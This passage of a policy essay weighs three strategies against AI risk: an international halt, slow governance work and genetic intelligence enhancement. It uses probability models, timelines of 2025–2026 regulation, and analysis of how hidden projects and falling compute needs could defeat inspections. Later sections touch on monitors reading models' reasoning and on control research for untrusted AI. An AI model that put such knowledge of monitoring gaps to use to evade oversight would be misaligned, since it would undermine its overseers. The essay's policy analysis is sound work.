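| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU postponement of the high-risk rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
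| US framework for pre-release access | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |
| US letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Hours |

### Where the speed came from

The two American actions needed more preparation than counting from their formal start suggests. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not have to be reviewed by several departments. The lead time was eight years if counted from the 2018 law.

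The government also had a place to test models. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing risks. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the federal government models to test before release since 2024.

The executive order also built on an earlier draft. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed signing a similar order because he worried that it would weaken America's lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* found the final text almost identical to the leaked earlier draft, except that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. His staff therefore had very little left to write once he changed his mind.

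### Where preparation was missing

Both actions also suffered because the government had discarded earlier preparation. The order closely resembles a compulsory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The government went 17 months without the policy, then rebuilt it in voluntary form.

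A Biden-era rule would have given the export letter a firmer legal basis by creating an export-control category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, so Commerce instead cited a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and applied it to foreigners everywhere. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", because someone who sends a model a question never receives the weights. One company sued within two weeks. The government relaxed the controls soon afterwards, but a government that wanted to keep dangerous models offline for years would need stronger legal authority.

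It would also need a public standard for deciding which models are dangerous. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and came after release.

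Australia's long wait to hear about the OpenAI agent's breach suggests that reporting duties were another gap. SB 53 was already in force, but it covers only a narrow class of critical incidents, and its incident reports go to California's emergency services office. After several such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from companies were not enough. Arnold wanted compulsory reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond before the next major incident.

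### Work that can't be hurried

Some governance work is slow because its steps have to happen in order. A standards body can't finish a standard until it knows what the law requires, a company can't build its compliance system around an unfinished standard, and an inspector can't check that system until the company has built it. The European Commission tried to overlap the first two steps by requesting standards before the AI Act was final, but the standards still delayed the steps that followed.

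Careers are slow for a similar reason. A graduate who joins a ministry in 2027 might write useful briefings within a year, but is unlikely to run a department before the 2040s. Explaining AI to an official who already has authority takes only weeks or months. ControlAI's campaigner did this kind of work with Canadian parliamentarians.

Coalitions tend to grow by recruiting people who recruit others. One with 50 active members that doubles every year will have 1,600 after five years. A donor who doubles the starting membership to 100 helps it reach 1,600 only one year sooner. Faster recruiting saves slightly more time, since a coalition that starts from 50 and doubles every nine months would reach 1,600 in three years and nine months. A shock such as a serious AI incident could bring in many people at once, but campaigners can't control when one happens.

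Policy research can take the longest. Dickens, in a review commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, says that ideally researchers would spend 10 to 20 years building a field and reaching a consensus before anyone campaigned for the results. He thinks this would probably be too late, and recommends writing legislation and briefing policymakers instead. He cites an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Dickens says he has no background in policy and spent only three months on the review, but the timetables above support him on this point. SB 1047 failed, but legislators used material from it in a law that took effect 15 months later.

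### What is preparation worth if AI arrives soon?

Some slow governance work still has value in a short-timeline world, because a frightened government can act faster if others have already done the preparatory work. Such preparation helped with the June 2026 actions, as it had with the Chernobyl convention.

In the earlier example of three strong bets, if preparation raised the halt's chance of success in a short-timeline world from 20% to 30%, the chance that at least one bet succeeds would rise from 59.6% to 64.6%. That gain would come from work that the simple version of the example treats as useless unless the timeline is long.

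The 10-point improvement is only a guess, and it depends on leaders deciding to act, since a drafted bill has no effect unless it is passed. If timelines are short, preparation is therefore better described as a way to improve the odds of a halt than as a separate bet, and it fails whenever nobody wants to stop.

Preparation also goes out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so later models that are just as capable could fall below that threshold. Someone has to keep revising the limits or write rules based on what a model can do. Political change can undo preparation even faster, as it did with the Biden-era rules. Staff and testing methods may last longer than executive orders. The federal testing centre began under Biden, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name.

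### Which governance work needs a long timeline?

Technical standards, new inspectorates, broad coalitions and careers that start at the bottom all need many years, as does any plan to spend a decade on research before proposing a law. Short timelines therefore threaten all of them, just as they threaten enhancement. Anyone who begins one of these today is mostly betting that timelines are long or that a halt will provide the time.

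Drafting a bill, briefing a minister or finding an existing legal power can take weeks or months. This work can be useful even if superhuman AI arrives in 2028, as long as somebody in office wants to use the results. A narrow law on reporting or whistleblowers takes one or two years, so it may come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. Dickens looked briefly at historical examples and thought that weak regulation had led to stronger regulation more often than not, but strengthening it also takes time.

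When work began years ago, the length of a new bet on it depends on how much remains to be done. The EU took more than five years to build its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission can use them now. Helping to write those rules in 2021 was a slow bet, but using them in 2027 may take an official only a few weeks.

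## Would a successful halt rescue the other two bets?

A halt of a few years would rescue much of the slow governance work. Enhancement that starts with embryos would need a halt of decades, and there are strong reasons to doubt that one could last that long.

### Alternatives and steps

Two bets are alternatives if either could solve the problem alone, and steps if the plan needs both. For example, a plane and a ferry are alternatives if a traveller can take either one to an island. If the only route is a train to the port and then the ferry, the train and ferry are steps, and the ferry is useless to her if the train doesn't run.

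Whether enhancement needs a halt depends on how soon superhuman AI would otherwise arrive. Enhancement could succeed without a halt if AI would take 50 years, but only after one if AI would take three.

In the earlier examples, a halt counted as a success in itself. With three strong bets, one of them a halt with a 20% chance in a short-timeline world, the chance that at least one succeeds was 59.6%. If a halt only gives the other two bets more time, and one of them still has to work, that chance falls slightly, to 57.6%, provided the halt lasts long enough. If the bets are weak, with only a 20% chance each even when timelines are long, it falls from 34.4% to 21.6%, because the other two bets would often fail even with the extra time.

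### What is a pause for?

Benson-Tilsen calls winning a pause or ban a top priority, but he asks in the *FAQ* what a pause is for. He doubts that a ban could stop every kind of AGI research, so the danger would remain until somebody found a more permanent solution. He compares pausing without looking for such a solution to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull.

He proposes to fix this with enhancement, the second step of the plan. Much more intelligent people might solve alignment. If alignment proved too hard even for them, they might work out how to keep a stronger ban in force, which would prolong the halt, the plan's first step.

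The computer scientist Wei Dai also favours a pause combined with enhancement, and he suggests that the later years of a pause could be worth more than the early ones, partly because each generation of enhanced people could speed up the work as they grew up. A good future may also depend on solving several problems. Suppose there are four, each with a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure on each. The chance of solving all four is then 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

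Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable. Researchers could use them for the easiest remaining alignment work, and AI systems could do much of it. He expects "pause and enhance", his name for the plan to enhance people during a pause, to take more than a decade even if AI helped with the biology. The enhanced people would be few and would still think at the speed of a human brain. Part of this disagreement is about what the pause is for, since three years could help alignment research a lot and do nothing for enhancement.

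Whole-brain emulation might avoid the long wait, because a computer could run many copies of an emulated researcher at high speed. But Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. A large effort with help from AI could bring the technology much sooner, but the halt would then have to leave enough AI and computing power for the research, and later for the emulations themselves. That would make the halt harder to enforce.

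### How much of enhancement's value depends on a halt?

Suppose enhancement has a 30% chance of working if it gets enough years. Suppose too that there is a 10% chance that campaigners win a halt and that it lasts long enough to provide those years. Let L be the probability that the default timeline is already long enough. Enhancement's total chance of success is then:

0.3 × [L + (1 − L) × 0.1]

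The first term in the bracket covers worlds where enhancement doesn't need a halt. The second covers worlds where only a halt can give it enough time. If L is 20%, the total is 8.4%, and 29% of that comes from the second term. If L is 5%, the total is 4.35%, and about 66% of that comes from the second term.

| Chance that the default timeline is long enough | Enhancement's total chance | Part that needs no halt | Share that runs through a halt |
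|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5% | 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 6% | 29% |
| 5% | 4.35% | 1.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 3.27% | 0.3% | 91% |

When L is below about 9%, more than half of enhancement's chance depends on the halt. Someone with timelines that short should treat enhancement mainly as the second half of the halt bet. As the third column shows, it offers little protection if the campaign for a halt fails.

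L also affects what would help enhancement most. If L is 5%, doubling the chance of a long enough halt to 20% would raise enhancement's total from 4.35% to 7.2% without any progress in biology. If L is 50%, the same change would raise it only from 16.5% to 18%. The halt also depends on enhancement if nothing else would make it safe to end. In that case, even a halt that lasted long enough would fail 70% of the time in this example, because enhancement would fail.

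### A year sooner or a year longer

Benson-Tilsen concludes from the two-step plan that if there is only one long-term way out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

For example, suppose enhanced researchers would find a solution 40 years from now. If a halt begins today and lasts 30 years, and companies then take three years to build superhuman AI, the solution comes seven years too late. Extending the halt by seven years would close the gap. So would finishing the enhancement programme seven years sooner, or any combination of the two that adds up to seven years.

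A donor can therefore compare the two by what they require. Extending the halt by a year requires governments around the world to give up another year of AI's benefits, while bringing enhancement forward by a year might take only a few more well-funded laboratories. But funding can't shorten childhood, so there is a limit to how far a donor can bring enhancement forward.

A longer halt helps alignment researchers and governments as well as enhancement. Faster enhancement helps even without a halt, if AI develops slowly. Unlike faster enhancement, a longer halt gives other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, more time to happen before safe AI could help prevent them. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year as the risk of existential catastrophe not caused by AI, which would add up to about 3% over a 30-year halt.

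### Could hidden research outlast a halt?

On the optimistic schedule, the first enhanced 20-year-olds are about 30 years away. Even if the biology were ready today, a halt would have to last at least 15 years, and hidden research is a serious obstacle to such a long halt.

Inspectors can find large data centres, but people working on better algorithms are much harder to detect. In one estimate that Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with 10% of the leading developer's computing power could match the best pre-halt models in a little over two years. With 1%, it would need about four and a half years.

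Research would probably slow during a halt, since fewer people would work on AI, with less computing power for experiments. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes that a hypothetical pause in 2028 would make AI progress five times slower. The table shows how long a hidden project would take to catch up if algorithms improved at their recent pace, half of it, or a fifth of it.

| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing power | Recent pace | Half the pace | A fifth of the pace |
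|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 22 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 13 years | 33 years |

Even at the slowest pace, a 15-year halt would require inspectors to keep every hidden project below about 4% of the leader's computing power, and a 30-year halt would require them to keep it below about 0.2%. A project that caught up with the old frontier would still need more time to build superhuman AI, but that might not take long if the companies were already close when the halt began.

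Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. But he calls hidden research a serious and potentially fatal barrier to pauses of several decades. Governments could try to detect all of it, but he thinks the surveillance this would require is frightening in its own right.

### Would governments keep the agreement?

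A halt could also end because its members stopped wanting it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Each new government would have to decide whether to keep accepting these drawbacks, perhaps long after the original alarm had faded.

Lifland puts the chance that an international deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. If that rate continued, the deal would have a 22–27% chance of lasting 15 years and a 5–8% chance of lasting 30. Even if a halt were certain to begin, this estimate would put its chance of lasting 30 years below the 10% assumed in the worked example.

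Assuming a constant failure rate is probably too pessimistic about later years, because an agreement that survives its first decade may be harder to abandon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although several countries built nuclear weapons outside it. A weakened agreement might also still slow AI without stopping it.

### Might a pause be hard to reverse?

Some people worry that a pause would last far too long. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on steady improvement in computer chips and rapid growth in investment. It argues that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, after which the boom would be difficult to restart. wolajacy considers this a reason not to pause, but a long delay would help anyone who needs decades for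 enhancement.

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

Human cloning offers some evidence that a ban can last. Many countries still forbid it about 30 years after the birth of Dolly the sheep. But governments and companies expect far more profit and military power from AI than they ever did from cloning people.

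The investment argument works best for private companies, which need enormous sums to train frontier models. A secret government project wouldn't need private investors and would benefit as chips and algorithms improved. An AI winter could therefore prolong a halt by years by weakening the pressure to end it, but it wouldn't remove the threat from hidden projects.

Governments could make a halt harder to reverse by dismantling the factories that produce advanced chips. A country that left the agreement would then have to rebuild them before it could race ahead. But a hidden stockpile of chips would give its owner a bigger advantage if everyone else had fewer.

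### Would ten years be enough?

The AI Futures Project wants a long slowdown, but one much shorter than embryo-based enhancement needs. Lifland writes that many years are necessary to make the risk very small, and he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably have to be international.

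The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a slowdown in a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

The plan also prepares for the deal to break down. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side might hold a kill switch for computing power that its rival had built since the deal began. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose that computing power, so neither would gain as much by leaving.

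Lifland prefers this approach to a complete halt partly because he expects deals to be fragile. If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers who had been allowed to use improving AI systems would have made more progress on alignment than those who had not. This is reasonable if AI can safely help with alignment, but much less attractive to people who think any AI capable of doing the hard parts would already be too dangerous.

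Enhancement would gain very little from the ten years in this scenario. Even if the first enhanced children were born in 2030, they would be only ten when superintelligence arrived. A method for enhancing adults might be ready in time, but only if somebody found one that worked.

### What could one or two years do?

Without a global agreement, a pause could be much shorter than ten years. In the fallback plan that Alexander describes, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. He gives leads of two months and six months as examples, and the companies would use that time for alignment research with very advanced AI. A pause that short would not help enhancement and would leave little time to pass new laws, although officials could use powers they already had.

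One or two years would do considerably more for governance. In that time, a government could find most of its large clusters of AI chips, train inspectors, and pass a narrow law, as California did with SB 53. It might also finish developing chips that report how people use them, if that work went quickly. But it could not build a system as elaborate as the EU AI Act from scratch.

The value of a pause would depend heavily on what people did with the time. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules and institutions that reduced risk afterwards. Progress might also partly catch up once the pause ended. Powerful AI would still arrive later than without a pause, which would give regulators more time to prepare, but the last and most dangerous stage of development could be shorter, leaving them less time to react.

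A short halt might also make another one more likely, as *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues. Others fear that a pause would use up public support, especially if it hurt the economy and AI then seemed harmless. The history of nuclear testing is modest evidence for the first view, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed two years after the collapse of a moratorium that began in 1958. But the Cuban missile crisis came in between, so the treaty can't be credited to the moratorium alone.

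For enhancement, the best use of a short halt would probably be to extend it. If a halt has a 9% chance of collapsing each year, which is about what Lifland's estimate implies, it has a 24% chance of lasting 15 years and a 6% chance of lasting 30. If governments used the first two years to improve inspections, and this halved the yearly chance of collapse from then on, those figures would rise to about 45% and 23%. This would help a 30-year enhancement programme about as much as shortening the programme to 16 years.

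## What do the bets depend on besides time?

A halt and slow governance work both require governments that can monitor AI development and want to restrain it. An international halt also requires rivals to trust each other's inspections. Enhancement doesn't need most of this, but the biology has to work and parents have to want it. All three bets get some of their funding from the same donors, and all three rest on the assumption that alignment is hard.

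### Can governments still find dangerous AI projects?

MIRI's draft treaty and laws such as California's SB 53 identify dangerous projects by how much computing power they use. This method works less well as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule with SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss those models.

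Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would impose costs on smaller developers. He said leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed limit (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest a much smaller gap for some frontier models.

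*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then uses three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computing power adds, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods. The estimate's range is very wide, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, largely because one of the three families implied much faster progress than the other two.

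Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so this model is 100 times over the limit. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, someone could train one under the limit in 4.2 years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would take 2.6 years. At the sixfold rate, a hidden project with 1% of the leading developer's computing power would also catch up in 2.6 years, instead of the 4.4 years implied by the slower rate that Carlsmith cites.

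The treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which should slow this down. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that limits on computing power would have to be very tight to slow such research dramatically, so governments would probably need to regulate the research itself. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI suggests keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. Tracking researchers would work much less well once AI could do the research.

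Developers can also make models more capable without a large training run. They can train a small model to imitate a stronger one, or let an existing model work longer on each problem. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to look for far smaller groups of chips.

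In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that Kaplan's disclosure is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some slowdown plans would publish new training methods, on the assumption that only monitored data centres could use them. One reply points out that Kaplan's claim covers "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used considerably more computing power.

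Frontier development as a whole is still extremely expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Most of its computing bill in the first half of the year went to research and development, according to Downing's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A project that had to do all this research itself would be hard to hide, but one that copied published or stolen methods could avoid much of the expense. Low training costs therefore threaten a long halt more than a short one.

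Governments have other ways to watch the companies they already know about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks this would miss too much. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical results on that measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because later training had improved them.

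Auditing how companies use their chips looks more promising. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They think robust audits could measure that share to within about 6 percentage points, even if companies tried to cheat. Limiting it could matter a lot if Tadepalli (2026) is right in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, and thinks more computing power for research explains much of the rest. But audits don't help inspectors find undeclared projects.

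Slow governance work depends on detection to varying degrees. Barnett says stopping, slowing and steering AI require largely the same monitoring, while rules based on legal liability or company reports depend on it less. Enhancement doesn't depend on detection unless it needs a halt to provide more time.

### Willing governments and rival states

A halt needs governments that want to restrain AI and can do it competently. The US government acted within hours in June 2026, but on weak legal authority. Before the midterm elections, Dickens wrote that AI regulation was unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration, but that there was a good chance the next Congress would be friendlier to it.

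International restraint also requires trust, or inspections good enough to replace it. According to Barnett, even a country that had declared all its chips would have to convince its rivals that it had no others. That could mean letting foreign inspectors into military data centres and classified research programmes. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban. The talks between President Trump and President Xi have not yet produced any public agreement on inspections.

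Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. He considers a refusal to accept inspections reversible, but progress in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. On this view, two more years of progress in training methods would hurt the chances of a halt more permanently than an uncooperative government in 2027. The two problems can also make each other worse, because inspectors have to search more places when training is cheaper, and governments may be less willing to let them.

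War between the United States and China would probably rule out a treaty, but a war over Taiwan could also cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. That might slow AI and give enhancement more time. War would do less damage to slow governance work, because a state such as California can pass reporting laws without China's agreement.

Enhancement needs very little cooperation between states, because it can go ahead if regulators approve it in one country with good laboratories and clinics. Parents elsewhere could travel there, as some already do for fertility treatment. The regulators don't have to be good at regulating AI. A worldwide halt, by contrast, can fail if one capable country refuses to join.

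### Will the public stay worried?

Public concern about AI makes it easier to win a halt and pass new laws. Dickens reports that AI regulation is popular with the American public, and concern about AI risk surged in September 2026. But a halt of several decades would need that concern to last. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI as a threat to restraint, and thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse. People who use AI at work every day may vote against a rule that takes it away, even if they worry about it.

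Campaigning could put people off. Dickens looked into the research on protests and found that peaceful ones tended to increase public support, while there was some evidence that violent ones backfired. He says he has no direct evidence about quieter advocacy, but he thinks it is unlikely to do more harm than peaceful protest.

Public attitudes to enhancement are a separate matter, and fear of powerful new technology could even reduce support for it. If Benson-Tilsen is right that only about 30% of people support using reprogenetics to raise intelligence, a campaign to ban that use could succeed. But where the law allows it, enhancement needs far less support than a halt does, because most people only have to tolerate it. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so if just 1% of parents used the technology, about 36,000 enhanced children would be born there annually.

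### One small pool of money and people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Benson-Tilsen was one of the people recommending grants. The fund also offered MIRI up to $1.6 million in matching money for its 2025 fundraiser. If the fund changed its priorities, it could hurt both the campaign for a halt and the effort to enhance human intelligence.

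These sums are small relative to the field's ambitions. Anthropic spends more on computing in an hour than the whole enhancement round was worth. Advocacy is also short of money. A quick estimate in Dickens's review put spending on getting AI safety measures adopted at less than 10% of spending on research.

The bets also depend on some of the same people. MIRI's staff campaign for a halt and help governments prepare to enforce one. The case for enhancement relies partly on the same thinkers. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives this first reason for believing that enhancement reduces the risk from AI: "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so." If Yudkowsky is wrong about the danger or how to avoid it, people may have chosen all three bets because of the same mistake.

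But other money could keep much of the work going if philanthropic funding collapsed. Fertility companies have commercial reasons to develop lab-grown eggs, governments pay their own regulators, and political funds support AI safety in elections. The collapse would probably do the most damage to campaigns for a strict halt and to the parts of enhancement research that don't help ordinary fertility patients.

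### What if alignment is easy?

All three bets depend on alignment being hard, but being wrong about that would have very different consequences from a short timeline.

Suppose alignment is certainly hard, so catastrophe follows unless one of the bets works. There is a 60% chance that the timeline is long enough for the bets, and if it is, a 20% chance that at least one works. The bets then lower the risk by 12 percentage points, from 100% to 88%. Now suppose the timeline is certainly long enough, but there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy. The bets again lower the risk by 12 points, from 60% to 48%. The risk is higher in the first case because the worlds where the bets are useless end in catastrophe, while in the second case those worlds are safe without them.

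An unnecessary halt would still have downsides, such as delayed medical advances. Dickens thinks the risk of extinction easily outweighs a delay of a few decades if future generations matter about as much as the present one. People who care mostly about those alive today could reasonably disagree.

Nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Dickens is fairly confident that researchers are nowhere near a solution. Even Kaplan, whose company builds frontier AI, gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that alignment would take generations to solve.

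Alignment could also be too hard for enhanced people. Enhancement would then lose its main purpose, and a halt would have to last indefinitely. Enhancement is therefore most valuable if alignment is too hard for people alive today but not for their more intelligent successors.

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would help in other ways too. More human talent could produce the cures and inventions people want from AI, which would weaken the motive for building it. More intelligent researchers might also recognise the danger sooner and be harder for AI companies to dismiss. One objection is that some of them would join those companies and speed up the work. Benson-Tilsen accepts the concern but replies that changing a society in which talented people build dangerous AI would take a lot of brainpower. That reply seems too optimistic, since the new recruits might build dangerous AI before anyone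 changed the society. Slow governance work would keep some of its value even if alignment were easy, because people could still misuse an AI that did exactly what they told it to.

### How independent is enhancement?

Political failures that would hurt the other two bets need not stop enhancement. If Congress refuses to regulate AI and China rejects inspections, scientists can still work on turning an engineered stem cell into a healthy egg, and parents may still want the result.

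Suppose the timeline is long enough for all three bets and there is a 50% chance that governments are willing and competent. If they are, a halt and slow governance work each succeed 60% of the time. Otherwise both fail, so each has a 30% chance overall. Enhancement also has a 30% chance, but it doesn't depend on what governments do about AI. Someone who backs only a halt has a 30% chance of success. Adding slow governance work raises that to 42%, while adding enhancement instead raises it to 51%.

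That nine-point advantage exists only if the timeline is long enough. If the chance of a long enough timeline without a halt is 10%, the expected advantage falls to 0.9 points. Any further value that enhancement gets from a halt again depends on politics.

| Condition | Halt | Enhancement | Slow governance work | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI stays detectable and expensive | Essential | Matters only if a halt must provide the time | Essential for limits on computing power, less so for liability and reporting rules | Weakening for single training runs; total development costs still rising |
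| Governments are willing and competent | Essential in every country that could build frontier AI | One permissive country may be enough | Essential wherever the rules apply | Quick action in the US, on weak legal authority |
| Rival states accept inspections | Essential for a long worldwide halt | Not needed | Needed only for international rules | No public agreement |
| The public stays worried about AI | Very helpful | Little direct effect | Helpful | Strong concern, but untested over decades |
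| The public tolerates genetic enhancement | No direct effect | Needed to avoid a ban | No direct effect | Perhaps 30% support for raising intelligence |
| A few donors keep giving | Important for campaigns | Important for research that companies won't fund | Important for advocacy, less so for government agencies | Small sums, with some donors in common |
| Alignment is hard | Largely unnecessary if false | Main purpose disappears if false | Still useful against misuse if false | Unsettled |

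## What would hedge these bets, and who should hold the hedge?

A hedge for the three bets has to improve the odds if superhuman AI arrives within about two years, but it doesn't have to be likely to work. For someone who thinks short timelines are probable and already holds several slow bets, a new bet with a 3% chance of success in a short-timeline world can be worth more than another slow one. One person can reasonably specialise in either kind, but funders need to check that someone holds each.

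### What could help within two years?

One possible hedge is a quick halt to AI development, which Jurkovic wants within 6 to 12 months. The others are meant to make superhuman AI less dangerous if it arrives on schedule, or to help people notice the danger in time to stop it.

Employees of AI companies can do safety research themselves and press their employers to spend more on it. Jurkovic wants them to ask for more computing power for safety, and for models whose written reasoning stays readable, so that monitors can check it for signs of trouble. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what the extra computing power might achieve. In the model, a company going through a period of very rapid progress divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, especially early on,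 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so nobody has to slow down. But these results depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

Independent assessors can work inside a company, examine unreleased models and tell outsiders what they find. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Such assessments can have an effect quickly, as METR's study of Anthropic did.

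Assessors still depend on companies for access, which may make some of them cautious. Hashim and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement attacking Anthropic in November, said many AI safety groups privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding.

An emergency plan settles who can order a company to stop, what evidence would justify the order, and how to check that the company has obeyed. The California report that recommended shutdown powers also called for independent monitors inside AI companies, who could supply that evidence. Jurkovic wants outside researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research, and how companies use their computing power. He sees these measurements as groundwork for a pause, but an official deciding whether to declare an emergency would need them too.

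The last candidate is alignment research aimed at the first AI systems that do research. If people could trust those systems, the systems might help align their more capable successors. In related work on *control*, researchers try to limit the damage an AI can do even if nobody can trust it. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez suggested in 2022 that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year without them.

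Benson-Tilsen thinks quick alignment is hopeless, and in the *FAQ* he compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon within 15 years. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Even if success is unlikely, a hedge may still be worthwhile, because a small improvement in a very likely world can be worth a lot.

These hedges could also fail together. Work inside companies, embedded assessment and much of the research on automated researchers all need companies to cooperate. A company that decided to race could cut its safety staff and remove the assessors at the same time. A government emergency order wouldn't need the company's consent, so it adds more protection than another hedge that depends on cooperation.

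### When is a hedge worth its cost?

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the timeline is long enough for the three bets, and that each then has a 20% chance of success. Together they provide 9.8% protection. A fourth bet of the same kind makes a difference only if the timeline is long, the other three fail and the fourth succeeds:

0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 2.05%

A hedge that works only in short-timeline worlds, with probability s, adds 0.8 × s. If it costs the same as the fourth slow bet, it beats that bet when s is above about 2.6%. If it costs twice as much, s must be above about 5.1%.

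The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of a long timeline. The last column replaces the weak bets with strong ones, which each have an 80% chance of succeeding if the timeline is long.

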